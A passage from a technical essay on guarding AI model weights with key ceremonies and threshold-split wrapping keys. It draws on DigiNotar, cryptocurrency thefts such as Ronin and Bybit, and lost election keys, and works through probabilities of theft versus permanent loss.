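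The CA/Browser Forum, an association of certificate authorities and browser makers, sets the rules for certificate authorities in its Baseline Requirements. To generate a root key, an authority must write a script and follow it. A qualified auditor must witness the process or have a full video of it, and must then report whether the authority followed the script. The authority must generate the key in a cryptographic module in a physically secure place, using trusted staff under multi-person control and split knowledge. Backing up, storing and recovering the key require at least dual control.

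These rules are strictest about creating keys, but they only recommend the script and the witness when an authority creates an intermediate key for its own use. An authorised person must deliberately give the command for each certificate signed with a root key, which rules out automatic signing but by itself requires only one person. The forum sets no threshold like IANA's three of seven, so one authority can require far more people than another to use its root key, and both can still comply.

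### DigiNotar

A root key ceremony does not protect the servers that use the keys beneath the root. In the summer of 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and took control of the servers that issued its certificates. DigiNotar kept its signing keys in HSMs, but the intruder could use the keys without copying them, because the servers could send signing requests to the HSMs. He issued false certificates this way for Google and many other sites.

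Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated the DigiNotar breach, identified at least 531 false certificates. Somebody used the false Google certificate to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. Fox-IT found that all the certificate servers belonged to a single Windows domain, so one administrator password gave access to them all. The intruder had also tampered with logs stored on the same servers, so DigiNotar could not be certain what it had signed.

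DigiNotar discovered the intrusion in July and revoked the false certificates it knew about, but did not tell the public. It missed the Google certificate, which an Iranian user of Google's Chrome browser exposed at the end of August by posting about a warning he had received. Chrome had a built-in list of the keys that Google's own sites could use, and the false certificate did not match. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities, and the company went bankrupt in September.

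An AI developer would be exposed in the same way if it held a careful ceremony for K but then let its inference servers use the HSM to unwrap data keys automatically. Separate permissions for each server would limit the damage, and logs sent to a system that the server's administrators cannot edit would at least show which keys the HSM had unwrapped.

### A ceremony for a weight key

The DNS root and certificate authorities can both afford ceremonies because they use the ceremonial key to authorise other keys, and those do the daily work unattended. A developer could arrange its wrapping keys in the same way. It would keep a root wrapping key, R, in offline HSMs at two sites, and use it only to protect backups of the working key K:

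Enc(R, K)

Online HSMs would hold K and unwrap data keys under the developer's rules. Officers would meet to create K, to install it in a new HSM or to recover it after a disaster. If the developer decrypted its most dangerous models rarely enough, it could keep K for those models out of the online HSMs and require a ceremony each time.

Delegation works less well for decryption than for signatures, though. IANA gives Verisign's keys authority for a few weeks at a time, and resolvers reject the signatures once they expire. K, by contrast, can decrypt a stored data key for as long as both exist. At each quarterly ceremony, a developer's officers could sign a permit listing the checkpoints that the online HSMs may open until the next ceremony. But only the HSMs' software would enforce the permit's expiry date, and a thief who had extracted K could ignore it.

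Losing or leaking a key is also worse for weights. If IANA permanently lost the KSK, it would aim to generate a new one within 48 hours and give resolver operators at least 30 days to install it. Root zone data is public, so nothing would become unreadable. A developer who lost every copy of K and R would lose every checkpoint that had no other usable copy. If a thief stole the KSK, IANA could publish a replacement within the same 48 hours, and the stolen key would become useless as resolvers switched over. Replacing K after a theft protects only the checkpoints that the thief has not yet copied.

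Theft of weights is also harder to notice than misuse of a signing key. A false signature is useful only if the attacker presents it to someone else's computer, which is how a Chrome user was able to expose the breach at DigiNotar. A thief who has decrypted a model can run it in a private data centre without revealing it to anyone.

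## How split custody has failed in cryptocurrency thefts

Thefts from cryptocurrency wallets are the best public evidence of how split custody holds up under attack. Transfers are recorded on a blockchain, a shared ledger that anyone can read, so a large theft is hard to hide. Victims also often publish accounts of what happened. The seven thefts described here totaled about $2.9 billion. Each victim used a system that required several keys, people or servers to approve a transfer, and no published account describes a thief breaking the cryptography.

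Companies split control of a wallet in two main ways. In a multisignature wallet, or multisig, each holder has a whole private key, and a program on the blockchain checks that enough of them have signed. This resembles quorum approval, except that the blockchain enforces the threshold instead of an HSM. In a multi-party computation (MPC) wallet, each holder has a share of one private key, and the holders' devices jointly produce a single ordinary signature without assembling the key, much as in threshold decryption. Anyone can look up a multisig's threshold and see which keys signed a transfer, but outsiders see only one signature from an MPC wallet and must rely on the operator to tell them how many parties produced it.

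### Keys within reach of one intruder

Ronin is the blockchain behind the online game Axie Infinity. Players moved money between Ronin and the larger Ethereum blockchain through a bridge, which holds deposits on one chain and issues matching tokens on the other. Nine computers called validators monitored the bridge, and a withdrawal needed signatures from any five of them. On 23 March 2022 an attacker withdrew 173,600 ether and 25.5 million tokens pegged to the dollar. Fortune (2022) put the loss at about $620 million.

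Sky Mavis, the company that developed the game, ran four of the nine validators. According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, the attacker tricked one Sky Mavis employee with a targeted message, used that person's access to get into the company's network, and reached all four. The fifth signature came from a validator belonging to Axie DAO, a separate organisation. In November 2021 Axie DAO had allowed Sky Mavis to sign transactions on its behalf because a surge of users was overloading the system. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission, and the attacker used it three months later.

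Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) counts five hacked private keys, but its description of the fifth suggests that the attacker did not need to copy it. The attacker got the Axie DAO validator to sign through one of Sky Mavis's servers. The intruder at DigiNotar used that company's HSMs in much the same way.

Ronin had chosen a threshold of five signatures because some validators lagged behind the blockchain or got stuck while synchronising. After the theft, it raised the threshold to eight, which would have left this attacker three signatures short. It also called the small number of validators the root cause and announced plans for 21 validators and eventually more than 100. That explanation is less convincing, because extra validators would help only if other organisations ran them and Sky Mavis's servers could not make them sign.

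On 23 June 2022, three months after the Ronin theft, a thief took about $100 million from the Horizon bridge of another blockchain company, Harmony. According to the security firm Halborn, any two of the bridge's five validators could approve a transfer, and the thief stole two private keys.

Harmony had protected its keys much as developers are usually advised to protect model weights. In a statement that Security Affairs quotes, the company said it had encrypted the stored keys with both a passphrase and a key management service, and that no single machine had access to more than one key in plaintext. The attacker still decrypted several of them. An intruder who takes over a machine authorised to remove both layers of encryption can obtain its key and then try the same method on the next machine, and a threshold of two means he needs only two keys.

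An AI developer could reproduce either failure with shares of a wrapping key, for example by letting one administrator manage all the holders' devices. The developer would need to estimate how many separate break-ins would yield enough shares. At Ronin, one seems to have been enough. Temporary permissions need particular care because people usually grant them when busy. If Axie DAO had given its permission an expiry date, the attacker would have had to find a fifth signature elsewhere.

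### A threshold that one account controlled

Multichain ran bridges between many blockchains and protected the bridges' funds with MPC, in which several servers signed jointly. On 21 May 2023 Chinese police took its chief executive, who goes by the name Zhaojun, from his home. Crowdfund Insider's *Multichain Halts Operations as CEO Zhaojun’s Sister Now Detained by Chinese Authorities* (2023) quotes the company's account. Staff contacted the people who operated the MPC servers and learned that their access no longer worked. All the servers ran under Zhaojun's personal cloud account, which nobody else on the team could log in to. The Block reported that police had also taken his computers, phones, hardware wallets and recovery phrases.

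In July, more than $130 million left Multichain in unauthorised withdrawals. The company held Zhaojun and his sister responsible, according to Blockworks' *Multichain*. Crowdfund Insider reported that the sister might be holding $220 million. By then, police had detained her too. These accounts all rest on the company's statements.

The effective threshold was one person, whatever threshold the software applied. The owner of a cloud account can usually copy its servers' disks, replace their software or lock out the people who run them, so having separate operators gave little protection against the account's owner. Because the operators depended on Zhaojun's account, they also could not sign anything after Zhaojun's arrest. According to The Block, this is why the project was at first unable to fix its problems.

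Multichain's customers could not have learned any of this from the blockchain, because joint signatures look the same whether the servers belong to ten companies or to one man. An AI developer's claim that five parties hold shares of its wrapping key would be just as hard to check from outside. An auditor would have to find out who owns the account behind each share and who can reset its password or shut it down.

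### Signers who saw a false request

Many holders keep their private keys on a hardware wallet, a small device that signs transactions without revealing the key. If malware on the holder's computer switches the request, the holder should be able to see the change on the device's own screen. But the screen often shows only a long string of characters, and approving such a string is called blind signing.

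WazirX, an Indian exchange, lost about $235 million in July 2024. It said its signers had approved a transaction that differed from what their screens showed. The American and South Korean governments attribute the theft to North Korea in the *Joint Statement on Cryptocurrency Thefts by the Democratic People’s Republic of Korea*, which they issued with Japan.

The lending platform Radiant Capital took more precautions than most. Important transactions needed three of eleven signatures, and The Record's *Crypto platform Radiant Capital says $50 million in digital coins stolen* reports that its developers used hardware wallets and lived in different places. The October 2024 theft began with a message on 11 September, in which someone posing as a former contractor asked Radiant's staff to look at a report on another company's security breach, according to The Record's *North Korean hackers behind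 $50 million crypto heist of Radiant Capital*. The file contained malware that infected the Apple computers of at least three developers.

When those developers approved what looked like routine transactions, their computers sent malicious ones to the hardware wallets. The developers had seen nothing wrong when they simulated the transactions with a separate tool and followed the industry's standard checks. Halborn's account helps explain how the thieves could collect three signatures. Transactions on Radiant sometimes failed for innocent reasons, so a developer who saw an error after signing would sign again. The thieves kept the first signature, and the second attempt went through as normal.

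Safe, which makes the multisig software Radiant used, told CryptoSlate that its interface had worked properly and blamed blind signing. Radiant moved to new wallets and changed its rule to four of seven signatures. This reduced the number of groups that could approve a transaction from 165 to 35 and forced a thief to deceive one more person, but it would not stop malware that deceives every signer in the same way. Radiant never recovered, and according to COIN360 it began winding down on 1 June 2026.

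### Bybit

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. Bybit kept the money in a Safe multisig wallet, which Cyfrin, a company that trains blockchain programmers, describes as three-of-six, meaning that at least three of six keyholders had to approve a transfer. Three people signed without knowing that they were helping the thieves. DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds* reported that investigators at the security firm Sygnia found no sign that anyone had broken into Bybit's own systems.

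The thieves had broken into Safe instead. The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) says that on 4 February a Safe developer downloaded a program presented as a stock-investing simulator, which gave the attackers control of the laptop. They then stole the temporary credentials that kept the developer logged in to Amazon's cloud, which let them bypass its second login check. Very few people at Safe had as much access as this developer.

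With that access, the attackers changed the code of Safe's website. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstructed what the new code did. It behaved normally for every customer except Bybit. When one of Bybit's signers approved a transfer, the code replaced the request just before the hardware wallet signed it, then restored the original details so that the next signer would notice nothing unusual. The replacement request gave control of Bybit's wallet to a program the attackers had written, and they could then empty the wallet without any more signatures.

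Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, was the last of the three to sign. Cyfrin reports that he checked the web address and the transfer's destination, which both looked right, but admitted he "didn't check fully" what his hardware wallet displayed. He received an emergency call half an hour later.

Communications of the ACM notes that the signers approved the transaction without verifying the details on their devices. Rivas and colleagues criticise them for trusting the website, but their comparison of the two requests makes the mistake easy to understand. The contents of both were mostly unreadable. The most telling difference was in the field for the type of operation, which had changed from 0 to 1. A careful signer who noticed the 1 might still have approved the request, because Bybit had approved a legitimate transaction of type 1 on 14 January.

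Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) appeared four days after the theft and recommended that signers use dedicated computers with limited connectivity. The firm acknowledged that it was partly inferring how Bybit worked. Sygnia's findings weaken the case for dedicated computers, because a clean computer would have loaded the same altered website. Trail of Bits also suggested that each signer recalculate the transaction's fingerprint with a separate program on a second computer and compare the result with the one on the hardware wallet. This would have been more useful, because the website's code could not have changed the recalculated fingerprint.

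Other defences would have relied less on the signers. The three signatures did not match the transaction on the website, and Safe's server could have detected the mismatch as soon as the first one arrived. Rivas and colleagues confirmed that the server now rejects signatures that do not match. They also argue that Bybit used a far more flexible wallet than it needed. A program that allowed only ordinary transfers could have shown each request in plain language and would have had no operation for replacing the wallet's own code.

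That last argument applies well to model weights, because a decryption request is much simpler than a blockchain transaction. The approver's device can be limited to signing requests that name a checkpoint, a purpose and a receiving machine. Changes to the list of approvers should need a separate procedure on a separate screen. Otherwise an approver who thinks he is opening a checkpoint for safety testing could be signing an order to replace his colleagues' public keys. The receiving machine is the hardest part to display, since its public key is another unreadable string. The device could store the keys of known machines in advance, show a name for each, and display a warning for any key it doesn't recognise.

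### Drift and approvals that never expire

Attackers may prepare for months before a theft. On 1 April 2026, thieves took about $285 million from Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain. *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says that Drift blamed the same North Korean group that investigators had linked to the Radiant theft. People posing as a trading firm had begun meeting Drift's staff in person in the autumn of 2025. They attended conferences and working sessions, helped fix small problems, and deposited more than $1 million of their own money on the platform.

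Drift had a "Security Council" of five people, any two of whom could approve administrative changes. The thieves persuaded two of them to sign transactions without realising that these transferred control of the platform. A Solana transaction normally expires after about 90 seconds, but these used a feature that keeps a signed transaction valid indefinitely, so the thieves could collect the signatures early and use them when they were ready. They then listed a worthless token as collateral, inflated its price by trading it among themselves, and borrowed real assets against it. Drift carried out administrative changes instantly, and the thieves drained it within minutes.

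Crowell & Moring recommend a majority threshold, such as three of five, and a delay of 24 to 72 hours between approving a major change and carrying it out. The delay seems more valuable. Ronin already had a majority threshold and lost twice as much as Drift. At Drift, the attackers had spent half a year befriending the staff and could probably have persuaded a third council member. A delay would have given the other three members time to ask what the change was for, provided Drift notified them.

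Approvals that never expire would also be dangerous in a system that guards weights. An approver who leaves the company, or becomes suspicious a week later, could not withdraw an approval to unwrap a data key. The HSM tokens that AWS uses expire for this reason. A delay would also suit an archived checkpoint that is not needed urgently, but it would be harder to impose on servers that must restart immediately.

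### Flaws in the signing software

Researchers have found ways to steal a key by attacking the protocol, although these seven thieves did not need them. In August 2023 Fireblocks, a company that sells custody technology, disclosed a set of flaws called BitForge, and the security firm Verichains disclosed another set called TSSHOCK. Both affected MPC wallets that produce ECDSA signatures, the type that Bitcoin and Ethereum use. In the worst cases, one dishonest participant, or a thief who had taken over one participant's device, could recover the whole private key, whatever the threshold.

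ECDSA signing is hard to split because the key holders have to multiply secret numbers held by different people. The affected protocols do this with Paillier encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers. Each holder creates a Paillier key, and the others send back replies encrypted under it. This is safe only if the key has the right mathematical form, and some of the wallets affected by the BitForge vulnerabilities never checked for proof that it did. A dishonest participant could supply a malformed key and learn something about the other shares from the replies. Developers fixed this by making each participant prove that their key was sound before anyone used it. BitForge also affected two-party wallets that carried on after a failed signature, although the published protocol required them to stop. Each failure gave an attacker a little information about the other party's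 share, so the fix was to make the wallets stop after a failed signature.

TSSHOCK described flaws in how some libraries implemented the proofs that participants exchange. Some libraries repeated a test too few times for it to be convincing. Others joined several numbers together before hashing them without marking where each one ended, so 8 followed by 26 looked the same as 82 followed by 6. Either flaw let a dishonest participant pass off a false proof as genuine. The fixes were to run the test the full number of times and to mark the boundaries between numbers.

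Threshold ElGamal avoids most of this problem because its holders work separately and have no secret numbers to multiply together. But the proofs that Shoup and Gennaro attach to partial results also depend on hashing several numbers, and a programmer could join those numbers just as carelessly. Wallet companies often build on the same few open-source libraries, and weight custodians would probably do the same. If all five holders run one library with a flaw like this, a thief who controls a single device might obtain the whole wrapping key.

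### What published thefts can show

It would help to know what proportion of losses came from stolen keys, deceived signers and faulty code, but governments and journalists more often sort thefts by victim or culprit. The joint statement by the United States, Japan and South Korea attributes five thefts to North Korea, worth about $659 million in total. The Record cites an estimate by United Nations investigators that North Korea took $3 billion from cryptocurrency companies between 2017 and 2023. Neither figure is broken down by technical cause.

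Published cases are also a biased sample. If a thief steals two keys from a wallet that needs three, no money moves, and the owner has little reason to tell anyone even if he notices. Trail of Bits says its clients usually refuse to publish its assessments of their systems, so outsiders rarely learn which precautions worked. Seven successful thefts therefore cannot show how often split custody fails, or whether two-of-five wallets fail more often than three-of-six wallets.

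The sample also overrepresents skilled attackers, because it leaves out amateurs who gave up at the second key. Victims, governments or investigators have linked at least five of the seven thefts to North Korea. This would make the record too pessimistic for most companies, but a developer that expects states to try to steal its weights faces attackers of this kind. The thieves who robbed Drift spent about half a year on the theft and deposited a little over $1 million. In their draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues assume attackers with budgets up to a thousand times that amount.

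A thief can meet a threshold of three without bribing or threatening three people. Leaving Multichain aside, none of these accounts mentions a holder who knowingly helped. At Bybit, the attackers obtained three signatures by compromising one developer at a supplier. At Radiant, the attackers had to infect three developers' computers, but all three developers received the same file. Vetting the holders for loyalty would have made little difference in either case.

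### Where model weights differ

Ronin took six days to notice the theft of about $620 million, because it had no system for tracking large withdrawals. It found out when a user complained that he could not withdraw 5,000 ether. The theft of a model checkpoint would be even harder to notice, because the developer still has the original after it is copied and no customer will complain. The nearest substitute for such a complaint is for someone to compare the HSM's log with the jobs the developer meant to run. That would reveal an approval obtained by deception, but it would miss a thief who had extracted the wrapping key and could work without the HSM.

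Owners can also sometimes limit or repair a financial loss. Five days after the Bybit theft, the FBI listed dozens of addresses connected with the stolen money in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) and asked exchanges to block them. By then, the thieves had already converted part of the money and spread it across thousands of addresses. Sky Mavis raised $150 million from investors and promised to reimburse Ronin's users. Neither remedy is available for weights, because a thief who has decrypted a checkpoint can make unlimited copies, and compensation does not remove them.

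In other ways, weights are easier to defend than cryptocurrency. Anyone who obtained three valid signatures for Bybit's wallet could send them to the blockchain, and Rivas and colleagues note that the attackers did this themselves. An HSM can sit on a private network and accept requests from only a few machines. A thief who had deceived three approvers would still need access to one of those machines and a copy of the encrypted checkpoint.

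The size of the weights may also give defenders time to stop a theft. The order that emptied Bybit's wallet would fit on a page, but a two-terabyte checkpoint takes about 27 minutes to copy over a ten-gigabit connection, and far longer if outgoing data is capped. Bybit took roughly half an hour to raise the alarm, so without a cap, even a developer who noticed as quickly would have almost no time to stop the copying. Size doesn't help if the thief already has the encrypted file, because a deceived quorum can give him the data key as quickly as Bybit's signers gave up control of their wallet.

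## Choosing the threshold and the holders: theft against permanent loss

A higher threshold makes a wrapping key harder to steal but easier to lose. If a developer raises the threshold of a five-share key from three to four, a thief needs one more share, but the owners can lose only one share, instead of two, and still recover the key.

### Two sums

Suppose that over a year a thief has probability p of obtaining any given share, either by copying it or by winning over its holder. Each share also has probability q of becoming permanently unusable. If what happens to one share has no bearing on the others, the chance that the thief gets one particular set of k shares and no others is pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. There are C(n, k) such sets, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The thief needs at least t shares, so:

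P(theft) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from t to n

The owners lose the key when more than n − t shares are gone:

P(loss) = Σ C(n, k) qᵏ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from n − t + 1 to n

Take five shares, a 1% chance of compromise and a 5% chance of loss. With a threshold of three, the chance that a thief gets exactly three shares is 10 × 0.01³ × 0.99², or 9.80 × 10⁻⁶. Adding the chances of four and five brings the total to 9.85 × 10⁻⁶. The same calculation for other thresholds gives:

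| Threshold | Chance of theft | Chance of loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁴ (1 in 1,000) | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ (1 in 33,000) |
| 3 of 5 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ (1 in 100,000) | 1.2 × 10⁻³ (1 in 860) |
| 4 of 5 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ (1 in 20 million) | 2.3 × 10⁻² (1 in 44) |
| 5 of 5 | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ (1 in 10 billion) | 0.23 (1 in 4) |

The best threshold depends on how much worse theft would be than loss. Raising it from two to three lowers the chance of theft by about as much as it raises the chance of loss, so it is worthwhile if theft would be at least 1.2 times as bad as loss. Raising it from three to four lowers the chance of theft by less than one in 100,000 and raises the chance of loss by more than two percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if theft would be at least about 2,200 times as bad. A developer might believe this of a model that could help design weapons, but probably not of most models.

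These are yearly figures, and they assume that someone replaces missing shares at the end of each year. If nobody checks for ten years, each share has a 40% chance of being gone, and a three-of-five key has a 32% chance of being lost. With yearly checks and replacements, the ten-year risk is just over 1%. IANA requires its recovery share holders to prove possession every year, which is a small burden compared with the risk of losing the key. If a holder reports a loss between checks, waiting for the next one is still risky. With four shares left and a threshold of three, the chance of losing the key over the next year rises from 0.12% to 1.4%.

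A threshold above a simple majority can also make key generation less secure. *REACTIVE*, a study by Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira of the people who hold shares of election keys, describes an attack on Pedersen's protocol for distributed key generation that works whenever the honest holders receive too few points to reconstruct the dishonest holders' secret contributions. In a four-of-five scheme, two dishonest holders could wait for the others' public values, then choose a contribution that makes the combined public key match a private key they already know. They could then decrypt without the other two shares that the threshold is supposed to require. In a three-of-five scheme, the three honest holders would have enough points to catch them. Requiring all participants to commit to their public values before anyone reveals them, or to prove that they know the secrets behind those values,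 prevents the attack at any threshold.

### One event that reaches every share

The sums assume that each share needs a separate theft, which is the least realistic part of the model. Most of the cryptocurrency thefts described earlier succeeded because several keys or signers depended on the same company, account or website. Suppose there is also a 0.1% chance each year of a common-cause failure that gives a thief all five shares, such as a flaw in a library that every holder uses. The chance of theft becomes:

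0.001 + 0.999 × P(theft)

The risk of theft is then 1 in 505 with a threshold of two, 1 in 990 with three, and 1 in 1,000 with four. Raising the threshold from three to four now reduces the risk of theft by only 1%, while the risk of loss still rises about twentyfold. With a threshold of three, halving the chance of the common event would cut the risk of theft almost in half without making the key any easier to lose.

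Elections show how shares that look separate become linked. Some electronic voting systems split the decryption key among trustees so that the organisers cannot read individual votes. Benaloh and colleagues found that the trustees typically run identical software from a single supplier. At an election in Franklin County, Idaho, in 2022, each trustee's device worked only with that trustee's fingerprint. But the election administrator controlled the safes that held the devices, and staff had copied the keys to thumb drives in case a device failed and kept the drives in the same safes.

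The operators of the Swiss Post voting system generate four keys on four machines with different operating systems, so a flaw in one operating system is unlikely to expose all the keys. But the teams that run the machines all seem to work under Swiss Post's authority, so an order from its management could still apply to all four machines.

The backups in Idaho addressed a real problem, and better storage could have made them an advantage. If each of five holders keeps one backup of their share in a separate place, a thief has two chances to copy each share. This raises p to about 2%, but q falls to 0.25% because a share is lost only if both the original and the backup are lost. A four-of-five key would then have a 1 in 1.3 million chance of theft and a 1 in 16,000 chance of loss, both lower than for a three-of-five key without backups. But if the developer puts all the backups in one safe,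 anyone who can open it can steal the key.

Adding holders helps too. With seven shares and a threshold of four, the chance of theft is 1 in 2.9 million and the chance of loss is 1 in 5,200. But a developer may struggle to find seven people who do not share an employer, an IT department or a line manager.

### Keys that their owners lost

In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) could not decrypt the result of its election for directors and officers. Members voted from 17 October to 16 November using Helios, an online system that encrypts the ballots. Turner, in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*, reports that decryption required all three trustees. Two supplied their part, but the third had irretrievably lost his private key. The IACR annulled the election, called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake", and scheduled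 a new vote for 21 November to 20 December.

For the rerun, the IACR announced a two-of-three threshold, clearer written procedures and a replacement for the trustee, who had resigned. At the example's 5% loss rate, the new threshold lowers the risk of failure from 14% to 0.7%. The IACR had defended the old rule by saying it prevented any two trustees from colluding. Readers commenting on Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) pointed out that the new rule gives up this protection. One suggested three-of-five, which would keep the protection and lower the risk of failure to about 0.1%, but would require two more trustees.

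This case also gives a rough check on the 5% figure. According to *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), a paper on electronic voting, the IACR has used Helios every year since 2010. If each election had three trustees and no other key went missing, the IACR lost one key in 48, or about 2%. Those trustees had to keep their keys for only a month or two, while the holders of a model's wrapping key would have to keep their shares for years.

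Benaloh and colleagues describe a way to avoid such a failure without new mathematics. Three trustees sit around a table, and each gives a copy of their key to the person on their left. Any two of them then have all three keys.

A dispute between two cryptocurrency companies involved much more money. StakeHound issued tradable tokens to people who had staked ether, or locked it up to help run the Ethereum blockchain. In 2021 it said that 38,178 ether, then worth about $75 million, might have become inaccessible. It blamed Fireblocks, the custody technology company that later disclosed the BitForge flaws. Fernau's *Stakehound Accuses Fireblocks of Losing $74M of ETH* quotes StakeHound's claim that Fireblocks had caused the loss of two keys in a three-of-four scheme. StakeHound sued in Tel Aviv on 22 June 2021. Its law firm, Gornitzky, asserts in *Our firm filed a US$75 million claim on behalf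 of Swiss Stakehound* (2021) that the keys were under Fireblocks' control. According to The Block's *Staking company serves Fireblocks with a lawsuit over private keys*, StakeHound alleged in court documents that a Fireblocks employee failed to back up keys that were later deleted.

Fireblocks gives a different account. Its research team had helped with the project in December 2020, and it acknowledges receiving some of the shares. It says that StakeHound generated the keys, kept them outside the Fireblocks platform and did not follow its advice to give a backup to a third party. Fireblocks says it discovered the problem on 29 April 2021, when shares from a backup could not be decrypted during a recovery drill. Both accounts are claims by parties to a lawsuit, not findings by a court.

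Whoever was at fault, the arrangement StakeHound describes was fragile. A three-of-four key can survive the loss of one share. If four independent holders each had a 5% chance of losing theirs, the chance of losing the key would be 1.4%. If one company held two of the shares and would keep or lose both together, the chance would rise to 5.2%. A test restoration before the deposit would have revealed the problem while the ether was still accessible.

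### What a lost weight key would cost

The IACR could ask its members to vote again, but a developer's options depend on what else survives. If the model is still running, its weights are in GPU memory, and staff may be able to save them from there and encrypt them under a new key. The best security measures would prevent this. For its highest security level, RAND suggests storing weights in specialised devices that can run the model but cannot output the weights, so neither staff nor thieves could extract them.

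The developer can guard against permanent loss by wrapping each data key twice, under two wrapping keys with separate groups of holders. With two independent three-of-five groups, the chance of losing both wrapping keys in the same year is about 1 in 750,000. The chance of theft doubles, to about 1 in 51,000, because a thief can attack either group. This seems a good trade for an irreplaceable model, if the developer can find ten suitable holders.

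If no readable copy of the finished model survives, the developer has to train it again. In 2024 RAND cited estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and training a current frontier model may cost more. A second run would also take months and produce a similar but not identical model, so the developer would have to repeat the safety tests, and researchers could not use the replacement to study how the original behaved. Losing an hourly checkpoint during training might set the developer back only an hour if the previous checkpoint is readable. A developer could reasonably protect checkpoints and the finished model with different keys and thresholds.

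Holders can also make a model temporarily unavailable by being unreachable, even if they haven't lost their shares of the key. If each is unreachable 20% of the time, because of sleep, flights or illness, the chance that too few are available at a given moment is 6% for a three-of-five key and 26% for a four-of-five key. This delays access to an archive, but causes an outage if servers have to restart that night.

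### Keys that nobody can recover

RAND accepts the risk of permanent loss at its highest security level. Its "irrecoverable key policy" bars any alternative way to retrieve a key that protects weights. If the key is lost, the data is lost too, and nobody can regain access by escalating a request. A related rule puts security above availability, so staff may not break security policy even when the system is down. Any recovery procedure that helps a locked-out owner may also help a thief who can impersonate the owner.

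The policy does not mention thresholds. Spare shares in a three-of-five scheme seem compatible with it, because every route to the key still requires three shares. Leaving a complete copy of the key with a lawyer would violate the policy, and a separate set of recovery shares like IANA's probably would too. A second wrapping key is harder to classify, because it is another route to the same data key but could be protected as strongly as the first.

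A developer that has promised to preserve its retired models would find the policy hard to accept in full. Such a promise could last for decades, during which shares go missing, HSMs wear out and companies merge. The developer could keep the archived copy under its own key, with more holders and annual checks, and apply RAND's rule to the keys used for daily work. But the archived copy contains the same weights, so a thief would choose whichever copy was easier to steal.

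Sometimes the developer wants to make the data unreadable, because a contract requires it to delete a customer's fine-tuned model or because it decides an experimental model is too dangerous to keep. Finding and erasing every copy of a two-terabyte file, including old backups, is difficult. If all the copies are encrypted, the developer can destroy the key instead. With a three-of-five key, destroying three shares is enough, provided the holders have not kept copies of them and no machine has saved D. Holders cannot easily prove they have kept no copies. Benaloh and colleagues propose keeping election keys in devices that publish a signed statement when they erase their shares, though observers must then trust the devices' makers.

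The same arithmetic applies to sabotage. Any n − t + 1 holders can destroy the key or hold it to ransom by refusing to cooperate. That takes three people in a three-of-five scheme, two in a four-of-five scheme, and only one if every share is necessary. A developer that expects a bitter dispute among its executives should include deliberate refusal in q, as well as fires and forgotten passwords.

### Sites, vendors and countries

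Each site must hold fewer than t of the n shares, so that a burglar there cannot rebuild the key, and no more than n − t, so that the developer still can after a fire there. For a three-of-five key, both conditions allow at most two shares per site, so the developer could put two shares at one site, two at another and one at a third. For a four-of-five key, the second condition allows only one share per site, so the developer needs five sites.

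Splitting the shares between two sites can't protect the key against both burglary and fire, whatever the threshold t. If a fire destroys one site, the other needs at least t shares to recover the key. But it can have at most t − 1 if a burglary there must not yield the key. IANA can use two sites only because each has the whole root key instead of shares.

The rule also applies to HSM manufacturers, cloud accounts and countries, and the developer has to check each separately. With shares in only two countries, at least one government could either seize enough shares to open the checkpoint or block its recovery. Using three countries solves that problem in theory, but staff may then need to arrange secure travel or connections across borders whenever they use the key.

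### Rules about who must take part

Developers often want certain people to take part, as well as a certain number of them. RAND, for example, would require several people to approve each authorised copy of the full weights, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. An HSM can enforce "two from security and one executive" as a policy. With a split key, the dealer can build the rule into the shares:

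1. Draw a random value A as long as K, and compute B = K ⊕ A.
2. Split A with Shamir's scheme among three security staff, so that any two can recover it.
3. Give a copy of B to each of two executives.

Any two of the security staff, together with either executive, can then recover K, but the three security staff alone cannot. Under the example's assumptions, the chance of theft is 1 in 170,000, slightly lower than for an ordinary three-of-five key. The chance of loss is 1 in 103, about eight times as high, because losing two security shares now makes K unrecoverable even if everyone else still has theirs.

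The structured rule is more useful against common-cause failures. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that a thief compromises the whole security team at once, perhaps through the person who manages its laptops. With an ordinary three-of-five key, the thief would then have enough shares. With the structured rule, the thief would also need an executive's share. The total chance of theft falls from 1 in 990 to about 1 in 39,000, assuming the same person does not also manage the executives' laptops.

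Each holder also needs a successor. A share that only its holder can locate may be lost when he dies, but telling his deputy where it is gives a thief another person to bribe. For an archive key, a reasonable compromise is to keep the share in a sealed container in a bank vault that two company officers must open together, as long as the extra share would not give those officers a quorum. The developer should also name replacements in advance, since a holder may leave during the same crisis in which the developer needs the key.

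Coercion is harder to handle. RAND scored the chance that various attackers could succeed with bribery or extortion against an arbitrary organisation. For each method, its experts' rough average was 60–80% for criminal syndicates and more than 80% for the most capable states. These scores suggest that a 1% chance of turning each key holder may be far too low for a determined state, although they don't measure that chance directly, because an attacker who targets an organisation can choose whom to approach. If the state had a 60% chance with each holder independently, it would obtain at least three of five shares 68% of the time, compared with 60% for turning a single holder. A majority threshold makes theft less likely than with a single holder only when each holder is more likely than not to resist.

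In those circumstances, the developer needs to make each holder harder to coerce. RAND's highest security level includes bodyguards and counterintelligence support for people who handle sensitive material. Keeping the shares in guarded buildings would also help, because a kidnapper could not get a share just by threatening its holder at home.

### Holders outside the company

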